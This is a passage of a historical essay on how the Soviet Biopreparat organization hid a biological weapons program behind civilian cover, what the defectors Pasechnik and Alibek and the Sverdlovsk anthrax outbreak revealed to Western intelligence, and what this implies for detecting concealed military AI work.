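# The defectors Pasechnik and Alibek, Western knowledge of Biopreparat, and the detection of concealed military AI work

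## Biopreparat, the treaty it broke and the two men who described it

Biopreparat was a nominally civilian Soviet organization that did much of the work of a secret biological weapons program employing about 65,000 people. The Soviet government founded Biopreparat in 1973, a year after signing a treaty that bans such weapons. The first senior insider to describe it to the West was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992. Western governments learned the scale and purpose of the program mainly from these two men.

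The figure of 65,000 covers scientists, engineers and support staff. It comes from *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, as reported in a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. *Biological Weapons*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, gives an older estimate of 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes. The estimates probably differ at least partly because they include different numbers of sites. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 statement for the US House of Representatives, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities belonging to Biopreparat and the ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health. At least seven or eight of these were mobilization plants, factories kept ready to make weapons material on order that were idle or did civilian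 work until then. The military also had a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The Fifteenth Directorate, part of the Soviet General Staff, directed the program.

### The American renunciation and the Soviet decision

The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon, in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, renounced all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating. He said they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He confined American research to defense, such as immunization, and asked the Defense Department for a plan to dispose of existing stocks. In February 1970 the White House extended the ban to toxins, poisons that living organisms make. The Army began destroying its stocks at an arsenal in Arkansas in July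 1971.

Nixon also backed a British proposal for a treaty on biological weapons alone. Earlier negotiations had covered biological and chemical weapons together, and the Soviet Union at first insisted on keeping it that way. It dropped this demand on 30 March 1971, when it and its allies submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. On 5 August, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical texts. With some amendments, these became the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg writes that at the end of 1971 the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons program.

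In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) traces that decision largely to Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo (the Party's ruling committee) and knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov presented genetic engineering to the leadership as a source of weapons because this was the quickest way to get money for the science. A top secret edict of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat.

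Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that recruits to the program had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was cheating and that the Soviet Union had to match its continuing program. The FBI and the US Army had themselves fed Moscow the false claim that the American program was secretly continuing, using a double agent after November 1969. The operation ended only in mid-1971, after the White House and the CIA had found out about it. Leitenberg considers the scheme extraordinarily foolish, but he concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that it did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. He adds that the Central Committee papers contain no reference to it, but this is weak evidence because the papers he describes begin in 1986, fifteen years after the decision.

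### What the treaty bans and what the drafters took out

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the treaty. Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, make, store or obtain biological agents or toxins of a kind or in an amount that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons and delivery systems for using such agents or toxins. Article II gave each party nine months to destroy what it had or turn it to peaceful use.

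Article I sets no numerical limit and lists no forbidden organisms. A laboratory may hold a dangerous agent if its purpose is peaceful, but the treaty provides no inspectors to check that purpose. A party that suspects another can consult it under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, including "all possible evidence" in the complaint. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could veto any investigation.

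The British draft of July 1969 had gone further in two respects. It banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, which the final treaty does not mention, and it provided for the investigation of complaints. CBW Events, a project that records the history of chemical and biological weapons policy, reproduces the text in its *July 2019 selections* (2019). The American-Soviet text dropped both provisions. The British had never proposed routine inspection, although Leitenberg describes the loss of the second provision as the loss of "on-site verification". Under their draft, a state that believed itself the victim of a biological attack could go straight to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay. A state that suspected another of making weapons had to go to the Security Council, which would decide whether to ask the Secretary-General to investigate.

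Fred Mulley, the British minister who presented the draft, explained the difference by saying that a victim would gladly open its territory to investigators, whereas an accused state might well object. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*, a history of the negotiations, points out that the British tried to guard against a veto by attaching a resolution in which the Council would promise in advance to consider every complaint urgently, but this promise would not have constrained how members voted. Under the British draft, a complaint about Biopreparat would still have needed evidence from outside and a Soviet decision not to veto it, so it is doubtful that the lost procedure would have exposed the program. The ban on research might have mattered more, because it would have removed one lawful explanation for the institutes' work.

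British ministers accepted the loss. Answering a question in Parliament in November 1971, Joseph Godber said that the final draft stemmed directly from the Soviet text of that March and was the best available compromise. He named the ban on use and the complaints procedure as the main differences from the British version and did not mention research (Hansard, 1971). According to Zanders, Western governments had by this time largely decided that nobody could verify a ban on biological weapons, and they preferred a treaty without verification to no treaty. The United States had taken the opposite line in 1968, when it warned London that it would attack any such proposal.

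France refused to sign the Convention. In November 1971 its representative at the United Nations warned of "disarmament without control" (CBW Events, *BWC Negotiations Chronology*). He argued that without international inspection, each state would have to rely on its own means of observation, and not every state had enough of them. France joined in 1984, but the Convention still has no international inspection. The parties agreed in 1986 to exchange data about their biological work, and in 1994 they set up a group to draft a binding instrument. Dando and Whitby (2025) list declarations, visits and inspections among the measures that the Convention still needs but is unlikely to get soon.

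### Observation from outside and testimony from inside

Technical means are ways of observing a state from outside without its people's help, mainly satellite imagery and intercepted communications. The French representative had these in mind. They work best on objects with a distinctive shape and a single use, such as a missile silo. Biological work is dual use, meaning that the same equipment and knowledge serve civilian and military ends. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory may have similar fermentation vessels and safety rooms, and staff with the same degrees. NTI, a Washington organization that works on weapons of mass destruction, concludes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons. A photograph can establish that a plant exists and is guarded, but it reveals much less about the plant's purpose, which is decisive under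 the Convention.

Insider testimony is an account of a program by someone who worked in it. A defector is an insider who leaves for another state and tells it what they know, but testimony can also come from a whistleblower, an employee interviewed years later, or a prisoner. German intelligence officers in the Second World War learned about the early Soviet program by questioning captured soldiers who had worked in military facilities. Zilinskas judges that some of what they collected was wrong but much of it was worthwhile.

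Insiders know some of a secret program's purposes, but rarely all of them. The Soviet authorities practiced compartmentation, telling each worker only what his or her task required. According to Zilinskas, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions or how the military meant to use the weapons. Some of what they later told Western researchers was secondhand. For example, Pasechnik described a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov had urged the Central Committee to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik had never read it and knew its contents from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

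### The two defectors and the course of events

Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultrapure Biopreparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's research institutes. He defected in late October 1989, and British and American officials questioned him at length. Zilinskas calls him the first defector from the Soviet biological weapons program.

Alibek, born Kanatzhan Alibekov, was first deputy head of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992. That position gave him knowledge of many institutes, whereas Pasechnik had run one. According to Wikipedia's article *Soviet biological weapons program*, Alibek confirmed after his defection that the program had been massive and still existed.

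The main events ran as follows:

- **1971:** The Soviet bloc proposes a treaty on biological weapons in March; the Central Committee expands the Soviet program at the end of the year.
- **April 1972:** The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain sign the Biological Weapons Convention.
- **1973:** The Soviet government founds Biopreparat.
- **March 1975:** The Convention enters into force.
- **1979:** Anthrax spores escape from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk.
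- **October 1989:** Pasechnik defects to Britain.
- **Spring 1990:** Britain and the United States deliver a joint démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, asking Moscow to end the program.
- **1991:** A British and American team visits four Biopreparat sites; the Soviet Union dissolves in December.
- **1992:** President Boris Yeltsin admits the program and decrees its end in April; Russia, Britain and the United States agree in September on mutual site visits; Alibek defects.
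- **1996:** The talks and visits under the September statement, known as the Trilateral process, come to a halt.

### The surviving evidence

Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from people who worked in its civilian half. Some defected, while others stayed in Russia after 1991 and later wrote memoirs or gave interviews. Leitenberg and Zilinskas questioned many of them for their history. These accounts describe the laboratory work in detail but contain little about strategy. When the two researchers asked how the Soviet Union had intended to use the weapons, the scientists could only make educated guesses based on conversations with military colleagues.

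Documents from the time are rarer. Vitaly Katayev, an official on the Central Committee's staff, kept the most important ones, Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, and Western researchers obtained them in 2006. Leitenberg says they prove with "absolute certainty" that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program while he was denying it to Western leaders. They also include a proposal, under discussion from November 1986, to destroy the weapons stockpiles and keep the rest of the program. The military's files remain classified. Zilinskas went too far when he wrote in 2016 that all contemporary documents on the offensive program were still classified, since his own joint history draws on some of them.

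Declassified Western estimates record what governments believed before the defectors arrived. A British committee reported in 1952 that it had "no firm evidence" of any Soviet biological weapons project, but later research has established that the program was by then more than twenty years old. The US Air Force's Air University has published a collection of policy documents that includes a National Intelligence Estimate from the Nixon years on Soviet chemical and biological warfare, which gives the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies.

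Site visits began only after Pasechnik had told the British where to look. The team that toured four Biopreparat facilities in 1991 found cleaned laboratories and was given flat denials, according to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*. Foreigners got a better view of what went on at Biopreparat and Ministry of Agriculture facilities later, when American and European programs paid to convert them to civilian work.

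No outsider has had comparable access to the military side of the program. The Soviet military's own records remain closed, and the three main biological laboratories of the Russian Ministry of Defense have never admitted foreign inspectors. The officers who ran the program have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, looked for a top secret Soviet decree of August 1967 on preparations for chemical and biological warfare, but found only an entry in the index to closed files. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that the program had ended.

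### The question for military AI

Artificial intelligence is also dual use. The same chips, data centers and engineers can serve a commercial product or a weapons project, so a government could hide military AI work inside organizations that look civilian, as the Soviet government did with its biological weapons work. Other governments would then need to know how much they could learn from outside about the size and purpose of the work, and which facts only a participant could tell them.

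## How a civilian organization hid a weapons program

### The decrees and the chain of command

The Soviet leadership set up the expanded weapons program and its civilian cover together, in a series of decrees between 1971 and 1973. After the secret edict of 1971, the Council of Ministers (the Soviet cabinet) created the Interagency Science and Technology Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics in 1972. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes it as a secret body that brought together the Ministry of Defense, the arms industry, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of Health and Agriculture. The virologist Vladimir Zhdanov chaired it, and the Party leader Leonid Brezhnev approved its members. In 1973 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers founded the All-Union Production Association Biopreparat to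 carry out the programs that the interagency council approved.

In 1974, another edict launched a program to bring biotechnology into Soviet medicine, farming and industry. Zilinskas treats it as the civilian counterpart of the 1971 edict. Soviet biology badly needed such a program, and it gave the government a legitimate reason to build laboratories and fermentation plants, so new construction alone would not necessarily have looked suspicious.

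Biopreparat formally belonged to Glavmikrobioprom, the civilian agency for the microbiological industry, but the Ministry of Defense paid for it, a lieutenant general headed it, and the Fifteenth Directorate supervised its work. The General Staff had created that directorate for the expanded program, replacing the Seventh Directorate. General Smirnov, who had run the Seventh, ran the Fifteenth until he retired in 1985.

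The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated all Soviet military production, set Biopreparat's work plans. Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), mentions nearly 300 projects in the last five-year plan that the Commission gave Biopreparat. A special directorate followed the work until Biopreparat could deliver it to the Ministry of Defense, which the staff called the Customer. Zilinskas thinks the Commission probably had no say in the original decision, because few people in the arms industry knew anything about the new biology. He and Leitenberg nevertheless consider the Commission crucial to the program's later survival.

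### Branches and numbers

Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, gives the usual totals of 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 people. She has visited 16 of the facilities and interviewed more than 100 of the scientists. Her figures for the separate branches are these:

| Branch | Sites | Staff in the program | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | just under 40 | about 30,000 | research, development and standby production |
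| Ministry of Defense | about 12 | about 15,000 | research, testing, production |
| Ministry of Agriculture | 6 | about 10,000 | weapons against crops and livestock |
| Ministry of Health | about 12 | no figure | search for usable disease agents |
| Academy of Sciences | 5 | no figure | research |

The sites in the table add up to more than 70, so the total of 40 to 50 must leave out sites with a minor role. The Health Ministry's institutes may be among those left out. Bozheyeva and colleagues describe its anti-plague institutes as mainly civilian, with some defensive work and no direct links to Biopreparat or the military laboratories. But they do not rule out that some of these institutes took part in offensive work, because senior specialists moved between the branches.

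Alibek's own figures have varied. In his 1998 testimony to the US Congress, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, he put Biopreparat at about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and the whole program at over 60,000 people. A year later, *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributed to him an estimate of about 70,000 people in all, with some 40,000 in Biopreparat, of whom about 9,000 were scientists and engineers. The 40,000 may include employees who did only civilian work, whereas Smithson's 30,000 covers only those who took part in the weapons program. Her figure is close to the 32,000 in Alibek's testimony, but she cites his memoir as a source, so the agreement does not confirm either figure.

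### Legends and clearances

With a workforce of this size, the program could stay secret only if most employees had no official knowledge of its purpose. Each Biopreparat institute therefore had two legends, or prepared false accounts of its work. The open legend, which local residents also heard, was that the institute did civilian research. Leitenberg estimates that about 15% of the work really was civilian and served as cover. Employees who needed to know more heard the closed legend, that the institute was developing defenses against biological attack. Only people with F clearance learned officially that the work was offensive. Leitenberg reports that 30 of the 4,200 staff at Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, had this clearance.

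The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive work, so an employee who believed the closed legend and repeated it to a foreigner would have described a lawful program. The legend was also hard to disprove, because the Soviet Union had a real defensive program and, as Zilinskas points out, often ran it in the same institutions as the offensive one.

Smithson describes four levels of access. Recruits from the best universities took seemingly ordinary research posts, such as studying how viruses cause disease, and were surprised to learn that they were forbidden to talk to scientists in neighboring laboratories. At the next level, they learned that their work was part of a secret program to defend the country against American biological weapons. One scientist vomited within minutes of hearing this. Those who rose further learned that the work was offensive, and a smaller group received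 details of particular weapons. Leitenberg describes three levels, but the two accounts are consistent if his F clearance covers both groups that knew about the offensive work. Employees signed a secrecy pledge at every level, and few ever learned everything their own institute did.

Igor Domaradski, a founder of Biopreparat and deputy chairman of the Interagency Council, did not think the legends fooled anyone, remarking that only a person with milk still wet on the lips could fail to see what the work was for. Smithson's interviews partly support him, since newcomers noticed the unusual security at nearby buildings and began to suspect a weapons project. But Domaradski had helped to set the program up, and he may have overestimated how obvious its purpose was to others. Suspicion was also much less useful to a foreign government than knowledge. A laboratory assistant at Vector who guessed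 correctly could have reported guards and rules of silence, which a defensive program would have had too, while one of the 30 cleared people could have said which weapons the institute was developing.

Compartmentation extended to the government itself. Party documents referred to the program as "special problems". Zilinskas says it was classified more highly than even the nuclear program because the Convention was about to make it illegal. According to *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Wellerstein's (2012) notes on a talk by Leitenberg, only four people in the upper ranks of the government knew the full story under Gorbachev. Many Soviet officials could therefore deny the program to foreigners without knowingly lying.

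### How the cover worked against different observers

Letters and orders identified institutes by post-box number, so anyone who intercepted one would not have found the institute's name. Biopreparat was P.O. Box A-1063, and its production base at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was No. 2076.

Foreign diplomats in Moscow could find Biopreparat's headquarters but learn nothing from it. The building was a yellow brick mansion on a narrow side street, once the home of the vodka merchant Pyotr Smirnoff. Alibek and Handelman describe how a car with American diplomatic plates once parked opposite. Several people got out, peered at the fence and drove off while KGB guards watched from inside. The staff talked about it for days. Military officers at Biopreparat had cover identities as ordinary scientists. Alibek, a colonel, never wore his uniform and carried two internal passports, one of which described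 him as a civilian employee.

The KGB guarded against leaks through two departments in every institute, which handled security, kept the documents and controlled all communications, so an employee could not easily remove papers or write to a foreigner unnoticed. People who objected to the work had nowhere to take their complaint, Smithson writes, because state censors reviewed everything before publication and special courts handled legal matters involving the facilities. Present-day Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the offensive program, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who are quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

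Foreign scientists might have recognized weapons research from a colleague's questions, but they rarely met Soviet weapons scientists. The authorities let only a few of the most trusted travel abroad and housed many of the others in closed cities that did not appear on maps. These restrictions also removed most opportunities to defect, and no senior figure did so until 1989.

Closed cities and travel bans did not hide facilities from satellites, but dual-use work looks much the same from above whether its purpose is civilian or military. Real civilian production made the purpose still harder to identify. Many Biopreparat plants made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale at home and abroad, so a trading partner who took the organization for a drug supplier was partly right. British bioscience companies dealt with Biopreparat, and Rimmington's *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons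 of Mass Destruction* draws on interviews with them.

Construction of the weapons plant at Stepnogorsk began in 1982 in the backyard of Progress, a commercial biotechnology plant, according to Bozheyeva and colleagues. Progress supplied the new plant with electricity, heat and specialists, and in return received some of its civilian inventions, such as a better way of making ethanol. The weapons plant also developed vaccines, medicines and herbicides. An analyst who noticed the weapons plant's power supply or the traffic around it could have attributed them to Progress.

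Alibek says that in the late 1980s he oversaw a plan to give Vector a stronger cover story. The World Health Organization allowed only two institutes to keep smallpox virus, and the Soviet one was a Moscow institute that did no weapons work. Moving the official collection to Vector would give the smallpox research there a lawful explanation. The plan also included sequencing the virus's full genome, which was easy to justify because it had real scientific value. Another part was to claim that Vector's genetic engineering was for developing vaccines, but Alibek doubted that foreign experts would believe this.

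### Mobilization plants

Research is easier to disguise than an arsenal. Wellerstein accepted that nobody could verify dual-use research but doubted that a state could easily hide tons of weapons material. The Soviet Union could plan for a large wartime arsenal without keeping all of it in peacetime because it had mobilization plants, which stood idle or did civilian work until ordered to produce weapons. Leitenberg estimates that the seven or eight known plants could have started producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. Issues in Science and Technology names six standby sites, at Omutninsk, Pokrov, Berdsk, Penza, Kurgan and Stepnogorsk.

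An inspector who entered one of these plants in peacetime would have found idle or civilian equipment and probably no weapons. Three of the plants kept starter cultures in cold storage, according to Alibek and Handelman, but vaccine makers also keep cultures. The Convention bans agents and weapons but does not mention spare factory capacity, so Soviet officials could have defended even an oversized plant as a reserve for epidemics. The plants were probably easiest to detect during readiness tests. Alibek says the program tested all its mobilization facilities after 1972, and any test that used real agents would have left evidence for a time.

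The Soviet Union did keep some weapons ready. Alibek wrote in his memoir that hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox were stored near Moscow and other Russian cities. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, an interview for American public television, he said the stores were at Ministry of Defense facilities. Biopreparat's own sites, the ones foreigners had some chance of visiting, therefore held little that an inspector could have identified as a weapon. Leitenberg found that in 1990 the stockpile still consisted entirely of older strains, none of them genetically modified, so even a sample from the military stores would not have revealed what the institutes were working on.

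### What the staff heard about the treaty and the Americans

Accounts differ on how much the scientists knew about the Convention. Leitenberg reports that officials told scientists at the military institutes about it, but also told them that the United States was breaking it and that they had a duty to defend the motherland. Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about it. They could have read in Pravda, the Party newspaper, that the treaty had entered into force, but Pravda did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires states to destroy existing weapons. According to The New York Review of Books, the authorities told their scientists that the Convention was only a screen for continued American weapons work. What scientists were told may have varied by institute and clearance level, and those who gave interviews after 1991 had a motive to play down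 what they had known. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had been "victims of our own gullibility", and he came to believe that the most senior officials had known the truth.

In August 1972 the United States tried to prove its good faith by letting the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three other officials tour former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American program was over, but may not have told the soldiers and officials below them. Supporters of the Soviet program could still say that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which no tour of a military laboratory could disprove. This supposed American arrangement closely resembled the one the Soviet Union was setting up with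 Biopreparat.

### The American disinformation

The double-agent operation that the FBI and the US Army ran against Moscow lent this story false support. It began in 1965, before Nixon's renunciation, as an attempt to mislead Soviet intelligence and defense scientists about American chemical and biological research. According to Wellerstein, the Soviets had observed an American test near Johnston Island in the Pacific, and the operation was meant to convince them that the test had involved a different biological agent. The FBI and the Army later added the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its program. The operation ended in mid-1971, but the false claims were hard to retract. Wellerstein asks who in Moscow would have believed an announcement that the Americans had invented part of the Soviets' intelligence.

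Leitenberg judges that the deception did not drive the Soviet decision, and he also points out in support that Soviet intelligence never identified a site in the United States where the supposed work was going on. This point is ambiguous, because if Soviet intelligence searched for such a site, somebody in Moscow must have taken the claim seriously.

Leitenberg's earlier book with Zilinskas gives the deception more weight. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes its claim that the false reports "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Both positions could be right, since the reports could have expanded the anthrax work without causing the decision to break the treaty. Ovchinnikov's campaign for research money and Smirnov's wish to save his program explain much of that decision on their own. Leitenberg is probably right about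 the decision, but his interviews with former officials cannot establish how the reports affected the General Staff, whose officers have always denied the offensive program.

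## What Western intelligence knew before 1989 and what it missed

### The 1965 assessment and the island in the Aral Sea

American analysts began the Cold War expecting to find a Soviet biological weapons program. *The Probability of Soviet Employment of BW and CW*, an estimate for 1951 to 1954, judged it "highly probable" that the Soviet Union was working on such weapons on a large scale. By 1965 the CIA was less certain. That year *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, a secret CIA article by Lexow and Hoptman, reported that a long and expensive search had produced "no firm evidence" of an offensive program.

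The earlier confidence had come largely from analysts' assumption that the Soviet Union would have a program comparable to the big ones the United States and Japan had run. German intelligence files and postwar defectors had also named a few people and places. Analysts then looked for signs of censorship in Soviet journals and for medical research that went beyond the needs of public health. They also studied Soviet propaganda about American germ warfare for hints of how much its writers knew about the weapons. They found little besides defensive work.

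Their main suspected site was Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. A former German intelligence officer named Hirsch had reported in 1951 that the Soviets moved their field trials there in 1936. Analysts surveyed the region's fishing, transport, geology and weather, but learned almost nothing about the island. In 1957, high-altitude photographs showed more than 150 buildings in two groups. The northern group had barracks for about 1,400 people, and a high wall surrounded the southern one. Farther south, tracks led to five sites, each with a tower and one or two small buildings.

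Photo interpreters had known the island for years as a suspected biological site and immediately assumed that it was one. On closer study, some of the evidence did not fit. Analysts considered and rejected a chemical range, a missile base, a prison and a fish-processing station, and were certain only that the layout was military. New photographs in 1959 did not help. Lexow and Hoptman give three objections to calling the island a biological test range. The apparent grids for measuring how a test cloud spreads were small and unlike those at known Soviet and American ranges. The island had no sophisticated airstrip and no facilities for decontaminating aircraft. People also seemed to live on a smaller island directly downwind.

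The original suspicion was correct, although the objections to it were reasonable. Smithson describes Vozrozhdeniye as the program's open-air test site, where the military ran tests on animals ranging from rodents to monkeys. In a 1998 interview, reprinted in Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001), the Russian general Valentin Yevstigneyev said that officers had taken munitions to an island in the Aral Sea and observed the clouds they produced. He said the purpose was to learn how to defend against such weapons, a claim that photographs could not have disproved. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet for Congress and the public, still labeled the island a "candidate" test installation.

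Lexow and Hoptman also argued that an advanced Soviet program should have come to light since the war, as the nuclear and chemical programs had, and they reported that CIA analyses now assumed only limited activity. That assumption may have been close to right in 1965. Smithson writes that Soviet military leaders themselves lost interest in biological weapons in the late 1960s, as their nuclear forces grew, until Ovchinnikov persuaded them otherwise. But inferring limited activity from a lack of evidence would have been badly misleading after the program expanded in the early 1970s. They also called for more "covert penetration", meaning spies, to improve on what analysts could infer from indirect signs.

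When the United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969, it was still trying to find out what the Soviet Union had. The American agencies had issued a joint 15-page estimate that year, the CIA's *Soviet Chemical and Biological Warfare Capabilities* (1969), which the agency's own list, *National Intelligence Estimates Published During 1969* (1970), dates to 13 February. Nixon's staff apparently wanted to know more, and the decision paper for his renunciation, available online as *691117 National Security Decision Memo* (2013), ordered the Director of Central Intelligence to review what the agencies knew about other countries' chemical and biological capabilities.

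### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

The strongest evidence before 1989 came from an accident in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 km east of Moscow, where anthrax killed at least 68 people in April and May 1979. American agencies already suspected Compound 19, a Soviet military microbiology facility in the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime advocate of a ban on biological weapons, thinks the CIA showed him a satellite photograph of it as early as 1963. In the Statecraft interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalls that nobody was sure what went on inside.

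The first reports of the Sverdlovsk outbreak reached the West about six months later, through émigrés. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident with thousands of deaths, but gave no details. That month the CIA recorded an émigré's account of an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk, with 40 to 60 dead. The agency treated this as one of several possible explanations. It thought it would be surprising for the Soviets to handle an agent for which they had no effective vaccine or antidote.

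Early in 1980 the newspaper added that an explosion at a secret military installation had released anthrax spores the previous April. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and learned that the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had visited the city. The images had been available for months, but analysts recognized them as evidence of an accident only after the émigrés supplied a place and a date.

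A physician who had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and later emigrated to Israel gave the CIA further information. He had not treated any of the patients, but he had friends among the city's doctors and believed that the victims had inhaled the spores. He may also have given the CIA the name of the hospital that admitted them, No. 40. By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency had concluded that the evidence "points strongly to an illegal store of biological agents". In a memorandum from about the same time, the CIA called the evidence circumstantial but compelling.

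### The dispute over the meat

The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. On 24 March 1980 its news agency, Tass, said in an article titled "A Germ of Lying" that anthrax occurred naturally in the area, and accused Washington of stirring up tension. Soviet officials later said the outbreak came from cattle feed containing badly sterilized bone meal.

The timing of the cases seemed to support the infected-meat explanation. A cloud of spores soon passes, and textbooks said that people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within about a week, yet new cases had appeared for six weeks. Infected meat could sit in refrigerators and keep causing illness. American analysts explained the later cases by proposing two stages, in which some people inhaled spores in April and others later ate meat from cattle that the cloud had infected.

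Hoptman, who co-wrote the 1965 article, now ran a small CIA unit on biological threats, and he asked Meselson to examine the evidence. Meselson doubted the two-stage theory because it implied that some victims had intestinal anthrax, and the intelligence reports contained no sign of any. Most of the informants were also repeating what they had heard from Soviet doctors. Don Ellis, an American physicist who was living in Sverdlovsk on an academic exchange during the outbreak, had driven his children to school every weekday and noticed nothing unusual.

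Meselson found one important clue in a Soviet veterinary journal, which named villages where livestock had died. When he located them on a map, four lay in a straight line, but he thought they might just be on the same highway. He decided only a visit to the city could settle the question, and the CIA gave him a map with the facility's coordinates in case his hosts took him somewhere else. Moscow called off the trip after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner.

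In 1986 Soviet officials instead invited him to Moscow to meet doctors who had worked on the outbreak. That October a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences also heard the Soviet account. A memorandum by one member, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance with the BW Disarmament* (1986), called the account "very likely to be true" and the émigrés' testimony mostly hearsay. It added that the meat explanation did nothing to ease American concerns about secret military work, and advised Washington to press Moscow on the secret facilities and stop using the epidemic as evidence. The memorandum was wrong about the epidemic, but its advice to concentrate on the facilities was sound.

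Two of the Soviet doctors toured the United States in 1988. They reported 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Meselson called their explanation, tainted meat, "completely plausible", while the CIA dismissed it as a fabrication. CIA analysts noted, for example, the claim that so many victims were men because the head of a household got the largest portion of meat. That September, Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* appeared in a newsletter that complained that the American charges were "mechanically repeated" every year. Meselson now says that readers mistook his report of the Soviet account for his own opinion. But according to Wampler and Blanton, he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

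### The investigation of 1992 to 1994

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George Bush that an accident at a biological warfare installation had caused the outbreak, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Meselson went to the city with a team of researchers in June and returned in August 1993.

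Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructed the outbreak from other sources, including gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and an official list of 68 dead. Guillemin, an anthropologist, led interviews with families and survivors to establish where each patient had been in the first week of April.

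The team had home and work addresses for 66 patients. It placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Fifty-five lived or worked in the strip, and the other five had come to the army base next to Compound 19 for reserve training, which started on Monday, 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely during the rest of the month. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

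Autopsy slides showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes. The late cases also had an explanation that did not involve meat, since experiments on monkeys had found that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks. The American agencies had been right about the source of the outbreak, but much of the rest of their account was wrong or remains in dispute:

| Point | Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | Later evidence |
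|---|---|---|
| Source | military institute in Sverdlovsk | the same (Meselson and colleagues) |
| Deaths | hundreds | 68 on the official list |
| Spores released | up to 10 kg | less than a gram (Meselson and colleagues); other experts say pounds |
| Mechanism | probably an explosion | a missing exhaust filter, according to Alibek |
| Official response | total military control within two weeks | civilian health teams, with little or no military role |
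| Late cases | possibly food contaminated by spores | slow onset after a single exposure |

The quantity matters because a release of less than a gram could have come from lawful defensive work, such as a vaccine test, whereas several kilograms would point to production. Meselson's team calculated the amount from the share of people who fell ill at a ceramics factory downwind, but the calculation depends on how many spores it takes to infect a person, and results from monkey experiments differed by a factor of 150. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the estimate. Alibek also says that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The map of victims proves that spores escaped from the facility, but not what the staff were doing with them.

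### The assessments of 1985 and 1986

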